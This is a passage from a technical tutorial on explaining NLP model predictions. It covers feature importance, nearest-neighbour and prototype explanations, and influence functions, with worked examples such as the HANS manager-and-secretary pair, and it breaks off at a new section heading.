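# Explaining language models by examples, surrogate models, provenance and learned rules

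## What does feature importance leave unexplained?

Natural language processing (NLP) is the part of computer science that deals with human language, including tasks such as translation, classification and question answering. Most NLP systems today are neural networks, large formulas whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers why a text led to a particular output. Explanation methods are meant to give the reason in a form people can use. The most common kind, feature importance, gives each part of the input, usually each word, a score for its contribution to the output. Other kinds show examples that resemble the input or influenced the answer, fit a simpler model that imitates the original, trace the steps or sources behind an answer, or state the decision logic as rules.

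A model can score well on a test by exploiting an accident of the data, or rely on a person's gender where it should not. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, count finding such faults among the main uses of explanations. They also mention helping users, such as doctors, decide when to believe a model.

### From text to output

An NLP model takes in text and outputs a label or more text. It splits the input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers called an embedding. Layers of arithmetic then turn the embeddings into a probability for each possible output. A sentiment classifier, which judges whether a review is favourable, may have only two possible outputs. A chatbot has one possible output for every token that could come next, and it writes by picking a token, adding it to the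 text and repeating the process.

Training sets the adjustable numbers, or parameters. It needs a loss, a number that is small when the model gives the correct answer a high probability and large when it does not. In the notation of Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, a study of shortcuts in text classifiers, standard training looks for the parameters $\theta$ with the lowest average loss over $N$ examples:

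$$\theta^{*}=\arg\min_{\theta}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(f_{\theta}(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the model's output for text $x_i$, $y_i$ is the correct answer and $\ell$ is the loss. The search follows the gradient, which lists how fast the loss changes as each parameter changes. If raising a parameter would raise the loss, training lowers that parameter slightly. It adjusts all the parameters this way many thousands of times. A correct answer lowers the loss however the model reached it.

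### A score for every word

The gradient has a second use. Once training is over, one can hold the parameters fixed and ask how the loss would change if the input changed. A simple method of this type is gradient times input. Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, give token $t$ the score

$$s(t)=-\nabla_{e(t)}\mathcal{L}_{\hat y}\cdot e(t)$$

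In this formula, $e(t)$ is the token's embedding and $\mathcal{L}_{\hat y}$ is the loss computed as though the model's own prediction $\hat y$ were correct, because the aim is to explain what the model predicted, right or wrong. The dot means that the gradient and the embedding are multiplied entry by entry and the products added. For example, if the embedding had only two entries, 0.5 and 2.0, and the gradient's entries were 0.2 and −0.6, the dot product would be 0.1 − 1.2 = −1.1, and the minus sign in front would make the score 1.1. Tokens with positive scores support the prediction, and tokens with negative scores count against it. Han and colleagues then rescale the scores so that their absolute values add up to one across the text.

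Lyu and colleagues use a linear model, $y=\sum_i w_i x_i$, to explain why the gradient is multiplied by the input. The gradient for feature $i$ is the weight $w_i$, which measures how sensitive the output is to that feature. The product $w_i x_i$ measures how much the feature contributes to this particular output, so a feature with a small weight can still contribute most of the output if its value is large. For a neural network, the score is a linear estimate of how much the loss would rise if the token's embedding were set to zero. Because networks are nonlinear, this estimate can be badly wrong. For example, a word can score zero because the gradient is zero at that point, even though changing the word would change the prediction. Later gradient methods fix this zero-gradient problem, but they still return a list of scores.

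In some texts, a single word can nearly decide the label, so a list of importance scores explains the prediction almost completely. For example, a sentiment classifier labels "This movie is great. I love it." as positive. If "great" and "love" get the highest scores, the explanation is easy to understand and easy to check by replacing "great" with "OK" and seeing whether the probability of "positive" drops.

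### The manager and the secretary

Now consider a task where single words decide very little. Natural language inference (NLI) gives the model two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and asks whether the second follows from the first. Min, Yang and Wein (2025), in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, define the three usual labels: entailment if the hypothesis must be true given the premise, contradiction if it must be false, neutral if the premise does not settle it. Han and colleagues use this pair:

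Premise: The manager was encouraged by the secretary.  
Hypothesis: The secretary encouraged the manager.

The premise "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" entails the hypothesis. If the two nouns are swapped, giving "The secretary was encouraged by the manager", the hypothesis no longer follows. The premise still has the same seven words, but the swap changes who encouraged whom.

The pair comes from HANS, a test set that McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen built to catch models that rely on shortcuts (*Right for the Wrong Reasons*, 2019). The relevant shortcut here, lexical overlap, is to assume that a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words. In MNLI, a large crowdsourced NLI training set, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 examples that support this shortcut and 261 that contradict it, so a model following it would be right about 89% of the time wherever it applies. They trained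 four models on MNLI, including BERT, a leading language model of the time. All four did well on MNLI's own test set, but on the HANS examples where the shortcuts give the wrong answer, their accuracy was mostly below 10%, with chance at 50%. BERT scored 0% on examples that simply swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

Larger models have since done much better. Min and colleagues report 82% on HANS for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, with no worked examples in its prompt. In the same study, BERT retrained on MNLI scored 52% and labelled 94.7% of the test examples as entailment. Ravuru and Srivastava had a language model rewrite examples to remove a suspected cue while keeping the meaning, then measured how the classifier's probabilities changed. By that test, BERT and its successor RoBERTa exploit word overlap when trained on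 MNLI. They found no exploited shortcuts in sentiment classification with the same procedure.

Suppose a model correctly answers "entailment" for the sentence pair about the manager and the secretary, and feature importance highlights "encouraged" in both sentences. A model that computes who encouraged whom could produce that highlight, but so could one that only matches words across the two sentences. Han and colleagues object that the scores may show which words mattered but don't explain why.

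Importance scores also don't show how the words combined. If every word made a fixed contribution wherever it stood, the original premise and the swapped one would add up to the same total and get the same label. They should get different labels, so word order must matter. A network does process word order, and its scores for the two premises may well differ, but those scores don't show how the order affected the prediction. The problem can appear even in sentiment analysis. Lyu and colleagues discuss the sentence "This movie is mediocre, maybe even bad". The prediction stays negative if only "mediocre" or only "bad" is deleted, so a method that scores words by removing them one at a time would rate both as unimportant.

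Feature importance methods can score more than single words. *CafGa* (2025) describes a tool that lets users group words into larger units, since a meaningful cue such as "made it worth it" may span several words. Other researchers have adapted gradient methods to score interactions between tokens, including on NLI. These methods are an improvement, but a high score for the combination of "manager" and "secretary" doesn't show whether the model got their roles right.

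Feature importance does not trace a model's behavior back to its training data. The formula for $s(t)$ includes the input and the trained model, but not the examples used to train it. If the model does rely on overlap, highlighting parts of the manager sentence will not identify the MNLI examples that led it to do so.

Feature importance leaves a similar gap when a model writes an answer from documents. If the prompt contains the premise, a dozen other texts and the question "Who encouraged the manager?", the reply "the secretary" might come from the premise, one of the other texts, or something the model learned in training. Scores over the prompt can suggest which passage the answer is sensitive to, but they cannot identify text outside the prompt. Lyu and colleagues also doubt that gradient methods carry over easily to generated text, which has no single output to take the gradient of.

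### Four other questions to ask about the pair

*A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues at IBM Research, 2020) sorts the field's methods into five techniques: feature importance, example-driven explanation, surrogate models, provenance and declarative induction. Each of the last four can be used to answer a different question about the manager and the secretary.

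Example-driven explanation identifies other sentence pairs that resemble this one, or the training examples that shaped the answer. A helpful example might be "The lawyer was advised by the actor", "The actor advised the lawyer", labelled entailment, because it also turns a passive sentence into an active one. It would be less reassuring if the training pairs had nothing in common except repeated words, which is roughly what Han and colleagues found when they traced the original pair's correct answer to its most influential training examples.

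A surrogate model is a simpler model that imitates the complex one. LIME, the best-known method of this type, deletes words from the input at random and fits a small linear model to the complex model's resulting outputs. Danilevsky and colleagues warn that a surrogate may reach the same answers by a completely different mechanism.

Provenance is the record of where an output came from. For this pair, it could be a chain of steps: the premise is passive, and the noun after "by" names the one who acts, so the secretary encouraged the manager, which matches the hypothesis. For the question-answering version, it would be the document the answer came from.

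Declarative induction asks for the general rule, in a form people can read. Two candidates fit the pair equally well:

- If the premise has the form "X was encouraged by Y" and the hypothesis "Y encouraged X", answer entailment.
- If every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise, answer entailment.

Writing out the two rules makes the difference between them clear and suggests a way to test it. If we swap the nouns in the premise, the second rule still predicts entailment, but the first no longer applies. A learned rule may not describe what the network does, but it makes a claim precise enough to be proven wrong.

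### What the 2020 survey counted

Danilevsky and colleagues classified 50 papers from the main NLP conferences of the preceding seven years by technique and by two other properties. The first is whether an explanation is local, covering one output such as the answer for this pair, or global, covering the model's behaviour over all inputs. The second is whether it is post hoc, requiring extra computation after the prediction, or self-explaining, produced as the model predicts. Gradient times input, as described here, is local and post hoc, whereas a decision tree is global and self-explaining because anyone can read the whole tree.

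| Technique | Local, post hoc | Local, self-explaining | Global, post hoc | Global, self-explaining | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | 5 | 22 | 2 | 0 | 29 |
| Surrogate model | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Declarative induction | 0 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| Example-driven | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Provenance | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

More than half of the surveyed papers use feature importance. Only 4 papers give global explanations, against 46 that give local ones, partly because the survey covered work that justifies predictions and left out work on what models know in general. The 22 self-explaining papers on feature importance also call for some caution. Many of them infer importance from attention, the weights with which a network mixes information from different tokens, and researchers were already arguing over whether attention explains anything.

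That argument depends on the difference between faithfulness and plausibility. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects how the model reached its output. Plausibility is the degree to which it convinces people, whether or not it is faithful. Lyu and colleagues illustrate the difference with two extreme cases. A copy of all the model's weights would be perfectly faithful but would help nobody understand the model. If researchers asked people which words matter to them and presented the replies as the model's reasons, the explanation would be perfectly plausible but would have nothing to do with the model. The difference matters in practice because an explanation that looks odd isn't necessarily unfaithful. If "the" gets a high score in the manager pair, the explanation may be unfaithful, or the model may really depend on "the".

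Danilevsky and colleagues found that 32 of the 50 papers either didn't evaluate their explanations or did so only informally, by looking at a few and judging whether they made sense. Twelve papers compared explanations with some reference answer and nine asked people to evaluate them, with some papers doing both. One of the human evaluations had a single evaluator. An informal look can only show that an explanation is plausible, so in 2020 there was little evidence that these explanations were faithful, whether they used feature importance or one of the alternatives.

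Danilevsky and colleagues classified each paper by its main technique, but they say that some papers fit more than one category. Their example is QUINT, a question-answering system that gives the user two kinds of explanation. It shows the stored question template closest to the query, which is example-driven, and the database entries it used to fill in the template, which is provenance.

Lyu and colleagues review more than 110 methods and divide the field differently, by how a method produces its explanation. Their five families are similarity to known examples, analysis of the model's internal structures, backpropagation (gradients and related methods), counterfactual intervention (changing something and observing the effect on the output), and self-explanatory models. This splits example-driven explanation in two. Looking up similar training texts belongs to the similarity family, whereas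 estimating the effect of removing a training example counts as counterfactual intervention. So does LIME, because it works by deleting words. Networks that break a question into a small program of steps are classed as self-explanatory models. Lyu's scheme is more useful for asking what could make a method unfaithful, while the 2020 scheme stays closer to what the reader of an explanation receives.

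*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of large models, groups explanations by whether they concern input features, the knowledge inside the model, or the role of training samples. According to *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026), example-based methods are still less common than feature attribution in routine NLP work, but they are becoming more relevant for checking data quality and for accountability.

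## How can similar or typical examples explain a prediction?

The simplest way to explain a prediction by example is to find the training texts most similar to the input and show them with their labels. For the manager and the secretary, that would mean a few sentence pairs, each marked entailment, contradiction or neutral. Researchers usually measure similarity by comparing the vector, or list of numbers, that the model computes for each text shortly before making its prediction. Counting shared words instead would find pairs with similar wording, even if the model processes them differently.

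### Nearest neighbours inside the model

Rajani, Krause and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations*, did this for BERT and RoBERTa on NLI. They ran every training pair through the trained model once and stored the vector from the last layer. They then rescaled the vectors so that every entry had the same average and spread. A new pair goes through the same steps, which gives a vector $\tilde h'$, and a search program computes its squared distance to each stored vector $\tilde h^i$:

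$$d^i=\lVert \tilde h'-\tilde h^i\rVert^2$$

The $k$ training pairs with the smallest distances are the nearest neighbours, and the explanation consists of these pairs and their labels. The neighbours can also make a prediction of their own. Each neighbour gets a weight that shrinks with distance:

$$w^i=\frac{\exp(-d^i/T)}{\sum_{j\in K}\exp(-d^j/T)}$$

Here $K$ is the set of neighbours and $T$ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. The probability of a label is the total weight of the neighbours that have that label. Suppose three neighbours lie at squared distances 1, 2 and 3, with $T=1$. Their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the first and third have the label entailment and the second has contradiction, entailment gets a probability of about 0.76.

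Neighbours are most useful when the model is wrong. Rajani and colleagues trained BERT on 1,666 pairs from SNLI, a crowdsourced dataset for natural language inference. One test premise described a man in a white and an orange shirt jumping into the air, and the hypothesis was "A man's feet are not touching the ground". BERT predicted contradiction, but the correct label is entailment. The four nearest neighbours all mentioned colours, mostly purple and black, and were all labelled contradiction. This suggested that BERT had learned to connect colour words with contradiction. LIME, which scores words by their influence on a prediction, also gave high weights to the colours in the test pair.

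The same method revealed a side effect of an attempt to reduce shortcuts. Other researchers had asked crowdworkers to edit SNLI pairs slightly so that the right label changed. BERT trained on the enlarged set classified the jumping man example correctly. But on other pairs, its neighbours suggested that it now linked "not" in the hypothesis with contradiction, and its accuracy on entailment pairs containing a negation fell by 10%.

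A reader can see that BERT's vectors for two pairs are close but has to guess what the pairs have in common, because each vector has hundreds of entries with no obvious meaning. "Both mention colours" was a guess until LIME supported it. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey, counts nearest-neighbour classifiers among the transparent models, but warns that complex features or distance measures make them harder to interpret.

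### Does a similar example cause the prediction?

The main objection to this kind of explanation is that a neighbour may not have influenced the prediction. Closeness shows that the trained model represents two texts alike, but not that training on one affected how the model treats the other. An example that the model already fits almost perfectly has little effect on training, however close it is to the input. The model may have learned its rule from examples that are far from the input.

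To test whether neighbours matter, Rajani and colleagues deleted the 10% of training examples that turned up most often as neighbours, then retrained BERT from its starting point. Its performance dropped by an average of 4.6% across three runs, compared with 1.2% when they deleted the same number of random examples. Increasing the deletion from 10% to 30% lowered performance by another 6%, compared with another 4% for random deletion.

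These results show that frequently retrieved examples matter more to the model than average. Rajani and colleagues take this as support for a link between individual predictions and their neighbours, but the experiment doesn't establish that link, because they never deleted the neighbours of one test pair to see whether the model's answer to that pair changed. An example could also be retrieved often because it is typical of its class, and removing typical examples would hurt any model. Influence functions address the causal question more directly by estimating the effect of removing a training example.

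The objection is much weaker if the neighbours make the decision. Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors*, replaced the final classifier of trained networks with a vote, using a method that Papernot and McDaniel had developed for images. The method stores the vectors from several layers, finds the 75 nearest training examples at each layer, and predicts the most common label among them. Accuracy barely changed. On SNLI the voting model scored 81.0% and the ordinary one 81.2%, and on five other text classification tasks they differed by at most 0.4 points.

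In a model like this, deleting enough neighbours from the store changes the prediction. The neighbours still explain only the last step, because the network learned from the whole training set to place these texts close together. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021), a review, classifies nearest-neighbour explanation as post hoc because it starts after training. This is accurate, but the category includes both neighbours that determine the prediction and neighbours that are only shown alongside it. Rajani and colleagues' system had both kinds, because it used the neighbours' prediction only when the model's confidence was below a threshold. For BERT, the threshold was 0.74 on the small SNLI set and 0.95 on ANLI, a harder NLI dataset. On ANLI, this raised BERT's accuracy from 47.2% to 48.5%.

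Wallace and colleagues used the neighbours' vote to get better word scores, and did not show the neighbours to anyone. Their measure, conformity, is the share of neighbours that belong to the predicted class, so if 240 of 300 neighbours agree, conformity is 80%. A word's score is how far conformity falls when that word is deleted. This helped with words whose meaning depends on context, such as "terribly" in "terribly charismatic". In 66 positive reviews that they altered to include "terribly" before a word of praise, a gradient method nearly always ranked it as the most negative word (average rank 1.1), while its average rank with conformity was 7.9.

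### Landmarks and relevance

A network can also use examples in its decisions by taking similarity to them as its input. *Explaining non-linear Classifier Decisions within Kernel-based Deep Architectures* (Croce, Rossini and Basili, 2018) introduced a method for explaining such networks, and *Auditing Deep Learning processes through Kernel-based Explanatory Models* (Croce, Rossini and Basili, 2019) developed it further. One of their tasks was to sort questions into six classes by the kind of answer required, such as a location, a number or a human being.

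They picked 500 training questions at random as landmarks. They then compared each new question with every landmark using a kernel, a function that takes two texts and returns a similarity. Their kernel compares grammatical trees as well as word meanings, so it can match "Who encouraged whom" structures that a word count would miss. The resulting list of 500 similarities, $\vec c$, is the network's only input. The first layer multiplies it by a fixed matrix, computed from the landmarks' similarities to one another, so that dot products between the new vectors approximate the kernel. Ordinary layers then classify the question. The network classified 93.6% of the test questions correctly, close to the best neural models of the time.

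To find out which landmarks mattered, Croce and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts from the score of the predicted class and divides it among the neurons of the layer below, then repeats this down to the input. If neuron $j$ has relevance $R_j$, the neuron $i$ that feeds it receives

$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{z_{ij}}{z_j+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j,\qquad z_{ij}=x_i w_{ij}$$

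where $x_i$ is the output of neuron $i$, $w_{ij}$ is the weight of the connection, $z_j$ is the sum of all the $z_{ij}$ that enter neuron $j$, and $\varepsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. For example, if neuron $j$ has relevance 0.8 and its two inputs contribute 3 and 1, they receive about 0.6 and 0.2. At the bottom, each input is the similarity to one landmark, so each landmark ends up with a score. This is feature importance in which the features are training examples.

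A template turns the scores into a sentence. For example, one explanation is that "What is the capital of Zimbabwe?" refers to a location because it "recalls me of" the question "What is the capital of California?", which also refers to a location. Other templates give two analogies, or add a contrasting one from a class that the network rejected. If no high-scoring landmark fits the decision, the template gives the class and states that no reason is available.

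The method does not choose landmarks by similarity alone. "What was FDR's dog's name?" and "What was J.F.K.'s wife's name?" have a kernel similarity of 0.97 but belong to different classes. The network classified both correctly, and the method explained the first with a question about David Letterman's dog and the second with "What was Darth Vader's son named?". A search by similarity alone could easily have explained the question about Kennedy's wife with a question about a dog.

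This ties the explanation more closely to the decision than a search does, but the explanation mentions only one or two of the 500 landmarks that feed into the decision. The relevance scores come from a rule for dividing credit among the landmarks, and Croce and colleagues did not check the scores by removing landmarks. A good analogy can also support a wrong answer. The network classified "What is the sales tax in Minnesota?" as asking for a number, and the explanation compared it with a question about the population of Mozambique. The dataset labels the question "entity" because the annotators read the question as asking for a definition.

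### Prototype networks

Landmarks are a random sample, so many of them may be poor representatives of their class. A prototype network learns its own reference cases during training. In its simplest form, it stores a few vectors $p$ for each class $c$, encodes the input as a vector $z$, and scores each class by its closest prototype:

$$s_c(z)=\max_{p\in P_c}\exp\!\big(-\lVert z-p\rVert^2\big)$$

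The exponential gives a score of 1 at distance zero and approaches 0 as the distance grows. Suppose the nearest positive prototype to a film review lies at a squared distance of 0.5, and the nearest negative one at 1.2. The scores are $e^{-0.5}\approx0.61$ and $e^{-1.2}\approx0.30$, so the model predicts "positive". Because the model bases its prediction on these similarity scores, the closest prototype explains how it reached that prediction, which a retrieved neighbour normally doesn't.

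Published systems use more complicated rules. Das, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *ProtoTEx*, built a detector of propaganda in news sentences with 20 prototypes on top of BART, a language model from 2020. A linear layer receives the squared distances to all 20 and weighs them for and against each class. Two extra loss terms keep the $m$ prototypes and the $n$ encoded training texts $x_i$ together:

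$$\mathcal L_{p1}=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\min_i\lVert p_j-x_i\rVert^2,\qquad \mathcal L_{p2}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_j\lVert x_i-p_j\rVert^2$$

One loss term is small when every prototype is close to some training text, and another is small when every training text is close to some prototype. Das and colleagues reserved one prototype for sentences without propaganda. These sentences share only the absence of propaganda, so it is hard to say what a typical one looks like.

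In *Proto-lm*, Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour (2023) gave every class many prototypes, up to several hundred, and let all of them contribute to the prediction. They checked the explanations by removing prototypes from the final layer. Removing the prototypes most similar to the input lowered the model's confidence, while removing the least similar ones changed it relatively little. This is roughly what one would expect from a model that decides by similarity, but it confirms that the most similar prototypes have most of the influence on the prediction.

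### From a vector to a readable text

A learned prototype is a vector, a list of numbers that people can't read. Xie and colleagues represent each prototype with the text of the nearest training example from the same class, and Das and colleagues use its closest training examples. The model still compares inputs with the vector, so the text the reader sees has no direct role in the decision.

The difference can matter even when the text is close to the prototype. In the film review example, suppose the training review shown for the positive prototype is at a squared distance of 0.2 from it. The input is at a squared distance of 0.5 from the prototype, so by the triangle inequality, its squared distance from the displayed review can be anything from about 0.07 to 1.33. At the upper end, the displayed review is farther from the input than the negative prototype is, at 1.2. In that case, a model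 that used the displayed review in place of the prototype would predict "negative".

Some image classifiers avoid this by moving each prototype onto a real training example, so that the reader sees exactly what the model uses. Even then, the reader of a text prototype has to work out which of its many properties it stands for, such as topic, tone, length or grammar. Xie and colleagues describe the meaning of a learned prototype in NLP as an open research question. Proto-lm highlights the words that its encoder emphasised, which narrows the possibilities.

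Different prototypes can also collapse onto the same few texts. Das and colleagues listed the five nearest training examples for each of their 20 prototypes and found only 17 different texts out of a possible 100. After they normalised the distances, the count rose to 88 and the model became more accurate. Xie and colleagues found a mild conflict between accuracy and keeping prototypes distinct. When they pulled more prototypes towards each training text, accuracy rose slightly, but many more prototypes shared a text with another prototype.

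### Prototypes in models that write

Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, adapted prototypes to text generation with a design named PRISM and trained models of up to 1.6 billion parameters. At each position, PRISM compares the network's final vector $z_t$ with thousands of prototypes and keeps only the most similar, 32 in its largest model. The score for every possible next token is then a sum:

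$$\ell_t=Wr_t+\sum_{i\in\mathcal K_t}a_{t,i}\,(Wp_i)$$

Here $\mathcal K_t$ is the set of active prototypes, $a_{t,i}$ is the similarity to prototype $p_i$, and $W$ is the matrix that turns vectors into token scores. The residual $r_t$ is the part of $z_t$ that the prototypes fail to reproduce. In a small model trained on children's stories, the text "it can be fixed with a little" activated one prototype that favoured "bit", another that favoured "help" and "work", and a third that favoured "love" and "care". PRISM can also retrieve training passages that activate each prototype.

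The residual shows how much the prototypes leave out of the explanation. In a small model of this type, removing the residual raised the loss by 0.64, while removing the prototypes raised it by about 8.1, so the predictions depended mostly on the prototypes. Training with loss terms that pull prototypes and texts together raised the average similarity between a prototype and its nearest token vector from 0.18 to 0.99. The model predicted text almost equally well with or without these terms, so good predictions are not evidence that the prototypes are typical examples. Adding prototypes to a finished model worked less well, with a similarity of at most 0.47.

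Ley and colleagues did not move their prototypes onto training examples, because each position in a training text has one next token, while a prototype should stand for a range of likely ones. Another language model produces the prototypes' readable names, such as "water bodies", so the reader also depends on that model's interpretation of each vector.

They also tested whether changing prototypes changes the text. They flagged 86 of the 16,384 prototypes because their favoured tokens matched a list of sexual keywords, then subtracted five times each flagged prototype's contribution as the model wrote. On a scale from 0 to 2, an AI judge's average rating for sexual content fell from 0.668 to 0.154, while its rating for text quality stayed at about 1.0. The prototypes therefore affect the output, but such a large intervention is a poor measure of how much they normally affect it. PRISM's prototypes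 also sit at the end of the network, so they don't explain why the earlier layers activated them.

The word "prototype" does not always refer to an example. In *Prototype Transformer*, Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues (2026) replace attention with a module built on learned vectors called prototypes. Some come to represent concepts such as "woman", which may help people interpret the model. But Ley and colleagues point out that the vectors are communication channels with no tie to particular training examples.

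### What prototypes cost in accuracy

| Source | Task | Prototype model | Ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Das and colleagues | Propaganda, macro F1, BART-large | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Xie and colleagues | MNLI, accuracy, BART-large | 89.3% | 90.2% |
| Xie and colleagues | RTE (a small NLI set), accuracy, BERT-large | 76.2% | 70.1% |
| Xie and colleagues | Cancer abstracts, F1, PubMedBERT | 83.2 | 82.3 |
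| Xie and colleagues | Cancer abstracts, F1, BioGPT | 82.8 | 85.1 |
| Ley and colleagues | Seven benchmarks, 1.6B model, FineWeb-Edu data | 49.0% | 48.9% |
| Ley and colleagues | Seven benchmarks, 1.6B model, Nemotron data | 47.3% | 49.7% |

F1 combines the share of flagged items that are correct with the share of correct items that the model flags, and macro F1 averages it over the classes. Explaining predictions by examples usually lowers a classifier's scores only slightly, and sometimes raises them. The model built by Das and colleagues matched ordinary BART, whereas a plain nearest-neighbour vote on BART's vectors scored only 0.67. With all five language models that Xie and colleagues tried, Proto-lm lost up to 0.9 points on MNLI and gained 1.7 to 6.1 points on RTE. They tuned Proto-lm's settings for each task but took most of the comparison figures from earlier publications, so a difference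 of half a point means little. Their medical results were less favourable than their summary suggests. Besides the mixed results on cancer abstracts, Proto-lm made larger errors than both ordinary models when rating how similar two biomedical sentences are.

How far PRISM falls behind ordinary models depends on the model and the data. Its three smaller versions scored 1.3 to 2.1 points below ordinary models trained on the same text. The largest version matched the ordinary model on one dataset. On the other, it needed 50 billion training tokens to match what the ordinary model reached with 10 billion.

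### Precedents and wrong labels

An example can be useful even if it didn't influence the model's prediction. Doctors and lawyers often reason from earlier cases and can judge whether a past case is relevant. A similar patient's record with a known diagnosis gives a doctor evidence about the new patient. To support this kind of reasoning, Van Aken and colleagues built prototype networks that predict diagnoses from clinical text. Das and colleagues argue that similar sentences can teach readers what propaganda looks like, whereas highlighted words help little if readers don't already know. Next to a sentence about a "feeding frenzy", for example, their system shows one that calls an investigation a "witch hunt".

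Checking labels is another such use, because a wrong label is worth fixing whether or not it has done any harm. Rajani and colleagues deliberately mislabelled 10% of their 1,666 SNLI training pairs. For each pair in a separate set, they then compared BERT's prediction with the label of the nearest neighbour in the training set, and flagged the neighbour if the two disagreed. The method found 73% of the wrong labels (roughly 120 of 167), and 84% of the pairs it flagged really were mislabelled, which leaves a little over 20 false alarms. The usual approach, checking the training examples with the highest loss first, would have required going through about 65% of the training set to find as many.

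The method also found suspicious labels that nobody had planted. In the SNLI set with the crowdworkers' edits, one flagged pair had the premise "A person uses their laptop", the hypothesis "A person uses his laptop in his car" and the label entailment. The premise doesn't mention a car, so the label should be neutral.

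## How can a prediction be traced to the training examples that shaped it?

Deleting a test pair's nearest neighbours from the training data and retraining would show whether the model's answer depended on them. The same test works for any training example, even one unlike the input. For the pair about the manager and the secretary, one could remove a single example from MNLI, retrain the model, and see how confident the new model is in "entailment". Statisticians call this leave-one-out retraining. Most methods for tracing predictions to training examples try to estimate its result without retraining.

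Testing a whole training set this way takes one training run per example. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) studies a model with 8 billion parameters trained on C4, a web corpus of 365 million short passages and documents, each of which would need its own training run. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) adapted a tool from statistics that takes much less computation, the influence function. It uses gradients and curvature to estimate how an output would change if one training example had slightly more or less weight.

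### From one example to one query

The first step is to turn removal into a gradual change. Let $\ell(z,\theta)$ be the loss on example $z$ with parameters $\theta$, and let $\theta^*$ be the parameters that minimise the average loss over $N$ examples. Now give one example $z$ some extra weight $\epsilon$:

$$\theta_\epsilon=\arg\min_\theta\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \ell(z_i,\theta)+\epsilon\,\ell(z,\theta)$$

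With $\epsilon=0$ this is ordinary training. With $\epsilon=-1/N$ the extra term cancels the example's own term in the average, which removes the example.

The second step finds how far the parameters move. At a minimum the gradient is zero, because otherwise a small move would lower the loss further. The extra weight adds a push of $\epsilon\nabla\ell(z,\theta^*)$, and the parameters must shift until the gradient of the average loss balances it. How quickly that gradient changes depends on the Hessian, $H$, a table of second derivatives with one row and one column per parameter. Each entry gives the rate at which the gradient for one parameter changes as a parameter changes, so the whole table describes how sharply the loss curves in every direction. A small shift $\Delta$ changes the gradient by about $H\Delta$. Setting $H\Delta+\epsilon\nabla\ell(z,\theta^*)=0$ gives

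$$\Delta\approx-\epsilon\,H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z,\theta^*)$$

Multiplying by the inverse, $H^{-1}$, converts a push on the parameters into the distance they move. The same push moves them less where the loss curves sharply and farther where it is nearly flat.

The third step carries the shift to the query, $q$, the input and output that one wants to explain. Its loss changes by about $\nabla\ell(q,\theta^*)^\top\Delta$. Per unit of added weight, that is

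$$\mathcal I(z,q)=-\nabla\ell(q,\theta^*)^\top H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z,\theta^*)$$

To predict the effect of removing the example, multiply by $-1/N$.

### An example with three numbers

Suppose a model estimates a single number $\theta$ from the data 1, 2 and 6, and the loss on a value $x$ is half the squared difference, $\frac12(\theta-x)^2$. The average loss is lowest at the mean, so the estimate is 3. The gradient of the loss on $x$ is $\theta-x$, which is $3-6=-3$ for the value 6. The second derivative is 1 for every value, so $H=1$.

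Adding a small weight $\epsilon$ to the 6 shifts the estimate by about $3\epsilon$. Removing the 6 means setting $\epsilon=-1/3$, so the predicted shift is −1. The actual shift is −1.5, because the mean falls from 3 to 1.5.

If the query is 4, its loss is 0.5 and its gradient is −1, so the predicted change in loss is (−1) × (−1) = 1. The true loss after removal is $\frac12(1.5-4)^2=3.125$, a rise of 2.625, so the prediction has the right sign but is less than half the true size.

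The gap has two causes. First, the formula uses the curvature from all three values, but removing the 6 leaves only two thirds of it. Dividing the formula's shift of −1 by two thirds gives the true shift of −1.5. Second, the formula treats the query's loss as a straight line. With the true shift, a straight line would predict a rise of 1.5, and the loss's curve adds the other 1.125.

The estimate improves with more data. With $N$ values, the predicted shift is $(N-1)/N$ of the true one, or 99.9% for a thousand values. But this model is a best case, because its loss is exactly quadratic and training reaches the minimum. Neural networks usually meet neither condition.

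### Which sign means "helpful"?

Removing the 6 raises the query's loss, so the 6 helps the model on this query. Koh and Liang's score for it is −3 because they measure how the loss changes when an example gains weight, so a negative score means the example helps. Multiplying the score by $-1/N$ gives the effect of removing the example and flips the sign.

*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) drops the minus sign from the formula, so the 6 would score +3. Han and colleagues also reverse the sign, but they use the loss for the model's own prediction, as in their word scores. A positive score then means that removing the example would lower the model's confidence in that prediction. They rescale the scores to average zero over the training set, so an example that scores zero has average influence, not necessarily none.

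In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) replace the loss with the log-probability of the output. They keep Koh and Liang's minus sign, but a positive score now means that adding a copy of the example would make the output more likely. From here on, a positive score means the example is helpful unless stated otherwise.

### Why influence differs from similarity

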